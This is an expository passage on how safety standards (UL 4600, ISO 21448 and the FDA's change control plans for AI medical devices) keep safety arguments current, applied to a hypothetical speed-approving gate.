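Industries that can't prove their products safe have found other ways to revise them. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, asks the maker of a driverless car for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe. The maker must also choose safety performance indicators, which measure whether the argument's claims remain true. If the case claims that other drivers almost never pull in less than 15 m ahead, for example, the company would count how often they do. If the number passes a threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise the argument, even if there hasn't been an accident.

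A gate's builders could adopt this almost unchanged by attaching an indicator to each premise of the proof. The indicator would show when a condition has failed, and the dependency trees that Ciliberto and colleagues proposed would show which guarantees rest on that condition. But the company chooses the indicators, and it can't count anything that it never thought of or that its sensors don't detect.

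ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but mistakes a picture on a lorry for a person. The standard divides situations into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. The maker tries to discover the unknown hazardous situations and make the known ones safe, and has to keep watching for new ones after the cars go on sale. This monitoring matters for staleness because a situation that was harmless during testing can become hazardous later.

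The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving changes before they happen. A law passed in December 2022 lets it authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them
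- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the retrained version finds at least as many strokes as before in a separate set of test scans. The maker can then install the new version without another application, but must not install it if it fails the test. Changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety generally need a new application, as do most changes to the plan itself.

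A gate could have a similar plan. The regulator might allow the braking figure to vary between 3 and 5 m/s², as long as an independent mechanic measures it every six months by a fixed method. Engineers could then prove in advance that the gate is safe for every value in that range, provided the measurement is right. But the plan covers only foreseen changes. If it left out slope, the gate would still approve the wrong speed on a hill even if the mechanic followed the plan exactly.
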